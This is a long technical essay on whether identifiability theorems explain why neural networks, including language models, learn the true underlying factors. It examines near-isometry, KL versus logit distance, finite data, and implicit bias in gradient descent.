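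The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Nobody knows C for a real corpus, and the theorem guarantees nothing if CΘ² reaches 1. With 1,000 factors, each stretched or shrunk by 10%, the distance from the nearest rotation is already √(1000 × 0.01) ≈ 3.2. The theorem also covers only the solution that fits the data exactly and is as close as possible to a local isometry. Finding that solution is difficult, and ordinary pretraining does not optimise for it. The choice of objective seems to matter, since Horan and colleagues found that a method designed to find local isometry recovered the factors of many image families, while ordinary deep autoencoders did not. The theorem does not cover noise or dependent factors.

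Other identifiability theorems may have no useful approximate version. Some, for example, require the mixing function to be piecewise linear, like the functions many neural networks compute. But with enough pieces, a piecewise linear function can approximate any continuous one, including a false solution. Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this with two Gaussian factors and a piecewise linear approximation of a swirl, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. They started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, and training moved it to a simple rotation of the data. The theorem guaranteed recovery up to a linear map, but the data favoured the swirl too weakly for training to preserve it.

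The theorem by Nelson and colleagues limits the distortion at every point, instead of combining it over all settings. Its error bound contains the same large constant as their theorem on middle layers, so with three factors the bound guarantees nothing once the distortion reaches 1%.

Actual recovery may be better than the bound. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four data sets with known factors and applied linear ICA to the representations. The table gives modularity, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when each coordinate contains information about only one factor.

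| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rendered shapes | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Photographs of a robotics set-up | 0.42 | 0.44 |

ICA helped a great deal on the rendered images. On the photographs, it made the factors easier to predict but otherwise hardly helped. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the best training settings, which nobody could do with a web corpus.

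### The moving square

Nelson and colleagues' example of the sliding white square shows what near-isometry requires. When a square 20 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels turn white on one side and 20 turn black on the other, wherever the square is. The ordinary distance between two images, however, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences:

| Shift in pixels | Pixels that change | Distance between the images |
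|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 160 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 800 | 28.3 |
| 40 | 800 | 28.3 |

The distance grows with the square root of the shift, then stops growing once the two squares no longer overlap. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) describes both effects for a moving disk. The levelling off does not matter here, because local isometry concerns only small shifts. The square root is a problem because the ratio of distance to shift grows without limit as the shift shrinks, so the mixing function has no derivative. *The multiscale structure of non-differentiable image manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) shows that a standard method of aligning images fails for the same reason, unless it works from coarse versions to finer ones.

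Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by blurring the images. They measure the length of the path that the blurred images trace as the square moves, divide it by a constant that depends on the blur, and let the blur shrink to zero. The result is proportional to the shift. They acknowledge that this new distance differs from the ordinary pixel distance, which an autoencoder's reconstruction loss usually measures.

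Real photographs have slightly soft edges, so they change smoothly when an object moves in small steps. But the rate of change depends on how soft the edges are. By Nelson and colleagues' formula, halving the blur makes the image change about 40% faster as the object moves. An object in focus would therefore have a different scale from a blurred one in the background.

A single moving factor is also an easy case, because any smooth family of images with one factor becomes an isometry if we measure the factor by how far the image has changed. With several factors, this is generally impossible. If the square's size also varies, a square 40 pixels wide has edges four times as long as one 10 pixels wide, so the same shift changes four times as many pixels. For this range of sizes, Nelson and colleagues' formulas allow distances to change by a factor of up to 2 and give an error bound of about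 15 times the diameter of the factor space.

### Photographs and texts

Lighting distorts distances in photographs even more. If the light on a scene becomes ten times as bright and the camera doesn't compensate, moving a cup changes the pixel values ten times as much. Even the light tunnel is far from an isometry. Because of the cos² term, turning one filter slightly hardly affects the brightness when the filters are aligned, but affects it most when they are 45 degrees apart. Turning both filters together changes little except the halo. This may be why the multiview method missed the angles, though Gamella and colleagues did not test that explanation.

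Donoho and Grimes, in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, asked which kinds of image satisfy such a condition and studied scenes in which one or several simple objects move. When a scene contains two disks that can't overlap, the set of possible positions has a hole, but Nelson and colleagues' proof requires a region without holes. *Learning Manifolds in the Wild*, which studies images gathered outside the laboratory, concludes that local isometry fails for all but the simplest families of images.

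Buchholz and Schölkopf give a reason for more optimism by showing that certain random functions are close to isometries when there are many more observed variables than factors. This happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A million-pixel photograph probably has far more pixels than factors, but neighbouring pixels depend on the same factors in similar ways, so the function that maps factors to pixels is not much like a random one.

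Even a perfect isometry might identify something other than human concepts. For an object of uniform colour, equal steps in its red, green or blue level change the pixels by equal amounts, but changing the hue of a nearly grey object barely changes them. Near-isometry therefore favours red, green and blue levels over hue, even though people who call a car orange are mostly describing its hue.

No obvious measure of distance between texts satisfies the condition. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning with a single word, whereas a translation keeps the meaning even though nearly every word changes. Words also can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the derivatives in these theorems don't exist. Measuring distance with a language model's embeddings would be circular if the goal is to explain why those embeddings reflect the true factors.

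## Near-optimal models: similar predictions with different representations

The theorem by Roeder and colleagues applies to two networks that give every token exactly the same probability after every context. Two real training runs always produce networks with slightly different losses and slightly different predictions after almost every context, so the theorem is informative about them only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly linearly related embeddings.

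The usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p′(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens y and the result is averaged over contexts x. If p is the true distribution of next tokens and p′ is a network's prediction, the KL divergence is exactly the amount by which the network's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A network whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the truth.

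The KL divergence weights each log-ratio by p(y|x). If one network gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds very little to the divergence. The proof by Roeder and colleagues computes the embedding from log-ratios without these weights, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones.

### Swapping two labels

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) uses this gap to construct pairs of networks that have an arbitrarily small KL divergence but embeddings that are not related by any linear map. The simplest case has two dimensions and four labels, for example horse, truck, car and deer.

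1. In the first network, the unembeddings have length ρ and point east for horse, north for truck, west for car and south for deer. The embedding of each photograph has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label.
2. The second network swaps the unembeddings of car and deer, so car points south and deer points west.
3. The embeddings of all car and deer photographs move with their labels, so every photograph still points towards the right one.
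4. In both networks, ρ increases while the embeddings stay where they are.

After step 3, both networks give the right label the same probability and differ only on the wrong ones. For a photograph of a horse, the first network gives car the lowest probability and the second gives deer the lowest. As ρ grows, the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence. It is 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12.

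The embeddings remain just as different. In the first network, the embeddings of cars and horses point in opposite directions. A linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second network they are at right angles, so no linear map relates the two networks' embeddings.

The swap also changes which concepts a linear probe can find. In the first network, a straight line separates the animals in the south and east from the vehicles in the north and west. In the second, horses are opposite deer and trucks are opposite cars, so no straight line separates animals from vehicles. Marconato and colleagues showed that if a linear property holds in one network, it holds in every equivalent network. Their result therefore doesn't extend to networks that are only close in KL divergence.

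The proof by Nielsen and colleagues rules out more than linear maps. They consider inputs near the border between two labels, such as truck and car. Two such inputs can have arbitrarily close embeddings in the first network but embeddings about 90 degrees apart in the second. Even a nonlinear map from the first network's embeddings to the second's would therefore have to be discontinuous along that border.

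They also checked the construction numerically, with labels spaced evenly around a circle and then shuffled. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They compared the embeddings using the mean canonical correlation, which pairs directions in the two networks so that the embeddings correlate as strongly as possible, then averages those correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the embeddings, but here it never exceeded 0.001.

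As a corollary, if every input in a data set has a single label, two networks can both reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

### Retraining an image classifier

To see whether this happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. They made the embeddings two-dimensional so they could plot them, and each of the ten classes formed a cluster.

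Some clusters, such as automobile and truck or cat and dog, were neighbours in all ten networks, but the arrangement of others varied. Airplane and bird were neighbours in five networks, while in four others the frog cluster lay between them. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another they lay between automobiles and horses. These two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

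The experiment shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently, but not what happens when the KL divergence between them is small. The divergence between these two networks was about 1.13, almost as large as their losses. This is a large divergence, since guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30.

Shuffling is also unusually easy to detect and hard to undo in two dimensions, because clusters around a circle have only two neighbours each, so most reorderings are not linear. In nine dimensions, ten cluster centres can all be equally far from one another, and any reordering of them is then a rotation or reflection, which is linear. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its unembeddings can't all be equally far apart.

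### Wider networks agree more

Nielsen and colleagues also varied the width of the networks' hidden layers while keeping the embeddings two-dimensional. They drew 20,000 points in a plane and labelled them by angle, with each class covering two opposite slices of a circle. They trained networks with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, using 20 seeds for each width, and kept those with accuracy above 90%.

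Wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations, and both measures varied less between pairs of networks. The trend appeared with 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes. But the accuracy filter removed more of the narrow networks. With six classes, 16 of the 20 networks of width 16 passed, compared with all 20 of width 256. With 18 classes, the researchers left out widths 16 and 32 because too few networks passed, and only 10 networks of width 64 remained.

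To compare predictions, they used a new distance based on log-probabilities, each scaled by how much it varies between inputs. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, a matching measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.000125 for 4,000. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks above was about 1.55, so the bound is uninformative for them.

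### A distance that counts unlikely tokens

In a second paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues use a simpler distance. A logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y), shifted so that the logits for each context average zero. The squared logit distance D² is the sum over all tokens of the squared difference between two networks' logits, averaged over contexts. Every token has the same weight, however unlikely it is. In the example with horses and trucks, D² is 2ρ², so it rises from 18 to 288 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

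A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ).

Here μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the d directions that the network uses. If they vary equally in all d directions, dμ is their total variance, so the bound measures the networks' disagreement relative to the overall variation in their logits. If the network hardly uses one direction, μ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The network can still meet the diversity condition, though, because that only requires μ to be above zero.

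The paper also bounds a dissimilarity measure that is zero only when the two networks are equivalent. This bound divides the logit distance by the smallest singular value among all choices of d + 1 tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000, two tokens with nearly identical unembeddings are enough to make that value tiny and the bound loose.

Training minimises KL divergence, not logit distance, so the practical question is whether the first controls the second. If both networks give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

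D² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000 = 0.00002, and only a network that gives every token the same probability reaches this value. Even then, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that D² is below about 230,000.

For realistic values of τ, the theorem's bound is looser than one that holds without it. Every log-probability lies between log τ and 0, so D² can't exceed N(log τ)² for N tokens. The theorem improves on this only if the KL divergence is below Nτ/4. For 50,000 tokens, that threshold is at most 0.25, and it is 0.0000125 if the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion.

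Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a KL divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte of text between seven training runs of Pythia-410M, a small open model, that differed only in the random seed. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.28 per token in the natural-log units used above, so the bound is uninformative for these runs even in its best case. Between Pythia models of different sizes, the divergence was 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte.

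Nielsen and colleagues use a two-token example to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, apart from the logarithmic term. Suppose one network gives the first token a probability of τ and another gives it 2τ. The token's log-probabilities in the two networks differ by log 2 ≈ 0.69 however small τ is, but the KL divergence between their predictions is less than 1.4τ, so it shrinks to zero with τ.

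### Copying a teacher's predictions

In distillation, developers train one network, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. The usual loss is the KL divergence between the two. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with losses based on logits, using five teachers and five students per teacher on three data sets:

- a synthetic set of points in a plane, with seven classes and two-dimensional embeddings
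- CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional embeddings
- SUB, a set of generated bird pictures in 33 classes, with ten-dimensional embeddings and a label for one attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest

The teachers for SUB learned both the classes and the attributes. The researchers then tested whether linear probes could predict the attributes from the students' embeddings.

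| Data | Student's loss | Accuracy on classes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

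On SUB, the teachers' embeddings gave 92% accuracy on attributes, compared with 3% for guessing. The students trained with KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers but lost almost all linearly readable information about attributes. Students trained with a loss based on absolute differences between logits reached 75% accuracy on attributes, slightly higher than those trained with the squared version. Increasing the students' embeddings from two dimensions to the teachers' ten improved attribute accuracy for the students trained on logits but not for those trained with KL divergence.

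The likely reason is that the attribute mostly affects the small probabilities of the wrong classes, which barely affect KL divergence. However, on the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than those trained to minimise it. The two kinds of student therefore didn't match the teacher's predictions equally well, and some of the gap may come from how well training works with each loss.

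A student trained to match a teacher's logits can also copy noise. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels may be meaningless, in which case the student would do better not to match them.

This remedy can't be used in pretraining, because a corpus provides only one next token for each context, not logits, and most long contexts occur only once. Estimating the log-probability of a one-in-a-billion token directly would require billions of continuations of the same context. Developers can preserve a teacher's linear structure in a student, but for pretraining they have no teacher whose outputs match the true distribution of text.

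### Does training avoid the bad cases?

A defender of the identifiability argument could reply that these are worst cases. The proof allows the embedding to be any function of the input, but a real network tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, automobiles and trucks were neighbours in every run, probably because separating them would have made the network worse at classifying pictures that resemble both. The results on wider networks also support the reply, as do experiments by Roeder and colleagues and by Reizinger and colleagues, which found substantial linear similarity in networks trained with cross-entropy.

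Nielsen and colleagues accept that real networks are often more alike than the bounds require, and suggest that other causes, such as the early phase of training, may explain this. That is plausible, but the similarity would then be a result of the architecture and training rather than the identifiability theorem.

The problem also affects theorems about the true factors, such as Reizinger and colleagues' theorem on classifiers, which compares a network with the true generating process instead of with a second network. Nielsen and colleagues note that such a theorem may therefore not guarantee the right representation in practice.

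A low enough loss would still be sufficient there in principle, because the scatter around the class centres is fixed and no class has a probability of exactly zero. But with 1,000 classes and a concentration κ of 10, a class can be e²⁰, or about 500 million, times less likely than the right one for an example that points directly away from its centre. The bound on the logit distance would then be informative only if the loss were within 0.0000005 of the minimum.

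### Is text any safer?

In text, several next tokens are often plausible, which makes the KL divergence more informative. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a vehicle so blurred that it is equally likely to be a truck or a car. The first network in the earlier example can point its embedding halfway between the two labels. In the second network, truck and car point in opposite directions, so any embedding that raises the logit of one lowers that of the other. Its lowest-loss prediction gives all four labels a probability of 25%. This raises its loss by log 2 ≈ 0.69 on each blurred photograph, or 0.07 on average, however long the unembeddings are.

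Text has many such cases. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are both plausible after "The meeting is on", so a network that placed them in opposite directions would predict badly. The texts Kishino and colleagues used have an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, the next token is roughly as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

But an embedding with 4,000 coordinates depends on 4,000 log-ratios. If only seven tokens are plausible in a context, the KL divergence there determines six of these log-ratios well, and the rest involve tokens that hardly affect the loss. Suppose that 1,000 tokens share 99% of the probability and the other 49,000 share the remaining 1% equally. If a second network raises the probability of half of these rare tokens by 50% and halves the probability of the other rare tokens, the KL divergence is only 0.0014, but the squared logit distance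 is about 15,000. Nielsen and colleagues also consider language modelling a risky case, because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

Other contexts help determine the unembeddings of these tokens, since a token that is unlikely in this context is likely in some other one. They constrain the embedding of this context only indirectly, to the extent that the network gives similar contexts similar embeddings.

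Real language models also disagree most where agreement would be most informative, in predictions that use context. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked the KL divergence between Pythia models trained with different seeds, measured on 4,662 tokens of text. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds each. Early in training, their predictions became more similar as the models learned how common each word is, largely ignoring the context. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the predictions moved apart as the models began to use context, even though their losses kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

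At the end of training, the runs agreed closely on tokens that were very easy to predict, and better on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. The KL divergence is therefore small where one token is almost certain, but we can infer little about the embedding from it. We could infer more from a small KL divergence where several tokens are plausible, but these models don't achieve one there. The trend with size suggests that larger models come closer to doing so, although the largest model compared here is tiny by current standards.

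## Finite data and gradient descent

Premise 4 of the argument requires a trained network to be close to the population optimum. It can miss that optimum in three ways. Write L for the loss on unlimited data and L* for the lowest loss that any function could reach. Then

L(trained) − L* = [L(best) − L*] + [L(fitted) − L(best)] + [L(trained) − L(fitted)].

The "best" network has the lowest L for a given architecture and size. The "fitted" network has the lowest loss on the training data, and the "trained" network is the one that gradient descent produces. The first bracket is the error from a network class that can't express the solution, the second is the error from too little data, and the third is the error from an optimiser that doesn't find the fitted network.

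The third bracket can be negative, and developers of language models rely on this. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a large enough network reaches its lowest training loss by giving the one recorded continuation a probability close to 1. Such a network would predict new text badly. Developers often avoid this by showing the network most documents only once or a few times. During a first pass every batch is new, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L. Training then tends to reduce the loss that the theorems use, but it stops when the data or the budget runs out.

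Reizinger and colleagues' theorem on classifiers assumes that the network learns the correct probabilities. But their 2025 position paper points to neural collapse, in which a classifier trained for many passes over the data can learn to give all the probability to the training label.

### What a finite-sample guarantee depends on

Much of the theory of finite data concerns losses. For example, *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) bounds how far a next-token predictor's test loss can exceed its training loss, but such a bound doesn't determine which representation the network learned.

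Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, do bound the error in the representation. They start from the theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues on auxiliary variables, in which a network learns to tell real pairs (x,u) from shuffled ones, and they adapt its proof:

1. With N samples, the learned score differs from the ideal one. The logistic loss is curved, so a small excess loss forces the average squared difference to be small too.
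2. Numerical derivatives replace exact ones. The proof's 2n equations, where n is the number of factors, now have small errors on the right instead of zeros.
3. Solving the equations magnifies these errors by at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix in the variability condition.

Write the true factors as functions of the learned coordinates, zᵢ = vᵢ(y), and let γ be the list of second derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ for one pair of coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of ‖γ‖² is at most a constant times

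(nC·e^(α/2)/σ²) · √(R + ν + α√(log(1/δ)/N)).

R measures how flexible the network class is, and it falls like 1/√N. The misfit ν is the excess loss of the best network in the class. No score is larger than α, and C limits the curvature of the error in the score.

If the misfit is zero, the bound falls like N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Halving σ quadruples the bound, and making up for that takes 256 times as much data. Weak variability makes σ small, as when websites' variances are nearly proportional. If the misfit isn't zero, the bound levels off however much data there is.

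The constants make the bound unusable in practice. Lyu and Fu derive α from the sizes of the weights. For a network with three layers, weight norms of up to 2 per layer, two factors and inputs of length at most 1, α is at least 90, so e^(α/2) exceeds 10¹⁹.

Lyu and Fu also make a small mistake in how they measure success. They state that γ = 0 implies that each factor depends on a single coordinate, but if z₁ = y₁ + y₂, the second derivative is zero and the factor depends on both coordinates. The proof can be fixed because its equations also contain the products of first derivatives as unknowns, and the same argument shows that these products are small.

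Their experiments used two factors and 5,000 or 10,000 samples. With five time frames as the auxiliary variable, recovery improved as they widened the hidden layers from 4 units to 64, then worsened as they went on to 512. In a second experiment, with another view of the same factors as the auxiliary variable, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 units with 10,000. This fits the bound, in which a wider network reduces ν but increases R. It isn't proof, because wider networks may also train differently. The theorem doesn't account for this, since it assumes that the optimiser finds the fitted network exactly and so covers only the first two of the three errors.

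### Sample sizes for interventions

Later results on interventions are sharper, but they require linear, noise-free mixing. Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, assume one soft intervention for each factor and the same number of samples from every environment. Their method estimates how the log-density of the data changes from point to point in each environment and compares the results. The number of samples needed to reduce the root-mean-square error to ε is proportional to (1/ε)⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Even then, each factor may stay mixed with its direct causes.

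Lee and colleagues prove a faster rate for interventions that change many factors at once. The error in their estimate of the mixing matrix is of order √(r log(pN)/N), where p is the number of observed variables and r is the largest number of factors that any one environment leaves unchanged, so halving the error takes roughly four times as much data.

Recovering the causal graph is harder, because the weakest causal link must be stronger than a constant times √(n² log(pN)/N). With n = 1,000 factors, p = 1 million observed variables, a weakest link of 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1, N must be about 3.6 billion. A web crawl has that many pages, but the theorem also requires linear mixing and data from sufficiently varied interventions.

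A recent preprint, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026), claims a much stronger result for nonlinear mixing, with matching upper and lower bounds and an error that falls as 1/√N. There are good reasons to give it little weight. In its simulations, the error in the best of 15 configurations fell only as N^(−0.0014). At that rate, a million times as much data reduces the error by about 2%, whereas the theory predicts a thousandfold reduction. Jiang attributes this to the optimiser, which may be right, but the experiments still don't confirm the rate.

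The paper's sample counts are also inconsistent with its risk rates. It gives excess risks that fall like 1/N for its own method and 1/√N for the earlier one, which would require on the order of 1/ε and 1/ε² samples to reach excess risk ε, but it states 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴.

### Concepts that appear ten times

All of these rates concern factors that vary in every sample, but many human concepts are absent from nearly every document. Suppose a concept, such as a particular village festival, appears in one of every billion documents, and so in ten documents of a ten-billion-document corpus. If a second concept is just as rare and independent of the first, a document contains both with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected number of such documents in the corpus is 10⁻⁸.

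| Frequency of each concept | Documents with the first concept | Expected documents with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 0.00000001 |

A theorem that assumes every combination of factors has positive probability can still hold for this corpus's distribution, but the network is never trained on the combinations that the proof uses. Collecting more text hardly helps, because it would take about 10¹⁸ documents for the two rarest concepts to appear together even once.

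Real concepts are not independent. The festival's name will often appear with the name of its village, which makes the pair more common but doesn't make the two concepts easier to separate. If they only appear together in the training data, a network can represent them as a single concept.

Such failures barely raise the loss. If each document has 1,000 tokens, and knowing about the festival would save 100 units of loss in each of the ten documents, ignoring it raises the average loss per token by 10^-10. A language model may still handle the festival sensibly because it has seen many other festivals and villages, but a theorem about unlimited data doesn't explain this generalisation from common concepts to a rare one.

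### Language models are still moving

Developers rarely publish the numbers that would help show how far today's models are from the optimum, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss per token) of the company's models on a fixed set of held-out code from its codebase. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76.

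The evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also been falling.

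The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, which OpenAI acknowledges is unknown. If a model has reached 0.76, the entropy can't be higher than that, so on this code GPT-3.5 was at least 0.23 above the optimum and GPT-4 at least 0.15. The bounds on logit distance guarantee nothing for unlikely tokens until the gap is far smaller than either of these. The newest models may be just as far from the optimum or quite close to it, but the speed of the recent fall in loss suggests that they haven't reached it.

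A falling loss curve isn't enough to determine which of the three errors is shrinking. The models differ in size, data and training method, and OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power. After pretraining, reinforcement learning changes the models that people use, with a different objective that the theorems on next-token prediction don't cover.

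### The path to the optimum

If the assumptions of an identifiability theorem hold, every global optimum contains the factors, so it doesn't matter which one gradient descent finds. But the theorem doesn't account for the starting point, step size or length of training, so it doesn't establish whether gradient descent will reach a global optimum.

Reizinger and colleagues compare theory and practice in self-supervised learning, where networks learn without human labels. These are the parts of their comparison that concern data and training:

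| Problem | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite data | Almost no finite-sample analysis | Scaling laws show the effect of more data |
| Finite training time | A crude account of mostly linear models, with no link to identifiability | Methods converge at different speeds |
| Loss saturation | Some insight from linear models | Nobody is sure why the speeds differ |
| Initialisation | Absent from identifiability theorems | Developers know which choices work |
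| Dimensional collapse | The generating process can define which factors are lost | Some tricks and penalties may help |
| Projector | No explicit result | Developers can reduce the problem but not remove it |

A small linear example shows how saturation and initialisation work. Suppose a network passes a factor through two weights in a row, a and b, and the best value of their product w = ab is s. The loss is ½(s − w)². If the weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, gradient descent changes the product at the rate

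dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

While w is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so strong factors grow much faster than weak ones. The table shows how long factors with s = 1 and s = 0.01 each take to reach half their final strength.

| Factor | Share of the initial loss | Time from w = 0.0001 | Time from w = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 1) | 99.99% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Weak (s = 0.01) | 0.01% | 230 | 691 |

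The loss drops almost to zero and then stays flat for a long time. If a developer stops training at time 50, the loss is close to its minimum but the network has hardly begun to learn the second factor, even though the only global optimum contains both factors. A smaller starting value delays that learning further, and if both weights start at exactly zero, the gradient is zero and the network never learns either factor.

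Similar things happen in large networks, although they are more complicated. Reizinger and colleagues cite grokking, in which the training loss levels off long before the network reaches the solution that works on new data. They also observe that a network very close to the optimal loss can still have a poor representation.

Saturation may be one cause of dimensional collapse. In the example, the direction for the weak factor stays almost unused until late in training. Augmentations can have the same effect. If two views of a photograph differ in brightness, the loss favours a final layer that doesn't encode brightness, so even at the optimum that layer has no direction for it.

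This also helps explain the projector, the last layer or layers that developers of image models discard after training. The loss compares views only at the final layer. If that layer is a matrix W applied to an earlier representation h(x), W can give brightness zero weight while h(x) still encodes it. The loss neither requires h(x) to keep brightness nor pushes it to remove brightness.

Reizinger and colleagues hypothesize a connection with identifiability. In the theorems on softmax models, the guarantee applies to the representation just before a final matrix. If a linear projector acts as that matrix, the guarantee would apply to the layer that developers keep. However, many projectors are nonlinear.

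### Can gradient descent make up for a missing theorem?

If a theorem's assumptions fail, some optimum may mix the true factors, but training won't necessarily find that optimum. Gradient descent might tend toward simple solutions, and the true factors might be the simplest way to describe the data. Researchers call such a tendency implicit bias because no term in the loss specifies it.

The false solution described earlier swaps position with lighting in outdoor photographs. To compute it, a network has to determine whether a scene is outdoors and then use a different rule for each case. A single lighting rule that works for all scenes is simpler to compute, and gradient descent may well find it first. The false solutions in proofs of non-identifiability are often contrived in this way.

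Some experiments support this. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues, networks still recovered the underlying factors under many violations of the assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues also ask why networks with enough coordinates and training time sometimes learn factors that no theorem guarantees they will learn. Something in training must be helping them recover these factors.

But the simplest solution that fits the data may not be the true one. Suppose a linear model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ (barking) and x₂ (fur) are equal in every training example, but y depends only on barking, so that y = x₁. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount and ends at ½ and ½. If fur is measured in units that make its values twice as large, gradient descent ends at 0.2 and 0.4, and fur accounts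 for 80% of the prediction. In both cases, a bias toward small weights leads training to one of infinitely many optima, but not to the correct one, which has weights 1 and 0.

The swirl experiment by Buchholz and Schölkopf is a nonlinear version of this, since training moved the network from the true solution to a simpler, false one. In Locatello and colleagues' disentanglement experiments, the random seed mattered more than the method. If gradient descent had reliably found the true factors, changing the seed would have made little difference. These networks were small, and larger ones may have more helpful inductive biases, but that would need evidence.

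Suppose a language model's last layer computes f(x) = Wh(x), and the entries of W and the unembeddings start as independent Gaussian numbers, with one variance for each matrix. Then plain gradient descent can't favour embeddings with one factor per coordinate over rotated versions of them. Rotating W and all the unembeddings together leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. Each gradient step rotates along with the weights, so a training run and its rotated copy are equally likely. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, breaks this symmetry. Its updates depend on the choice of coordinates, but that doesn't tie the coordinates to human concepts.

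Models with the same or nearly the same loss can also behave differently. Reizinger and colleagues cite their own 2024 work and a 2023 paper by another group to support the point that tiny differences in loss near the optimum can separate qualitatively different models. The losses can even be identical. If every program in a corpus of code is indented with spaces, two models could predict the corpus equally well even though one continues a tab-indented program correctly and the other produces nonsense. Tab-indented programs have zero probability in this corpus and add nothing to the loss, so even unlimited data can't distinguish the two models. Users will still type tabs, and which model they get depends on the architecture and training. The theorems don't cover the embeddings of such inputs either.

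Reizinger and colleagues want a theory that covers these choices, and they call it Singular Identifiability Theory. The name follows singular learning theory, which extends statistics to models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, if two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. The new theory would replace the unrealistic models of augmentation in current theorems with generating processes that match observation. It would also explain when and why representations converge, and help developers design and evaluate their methods.

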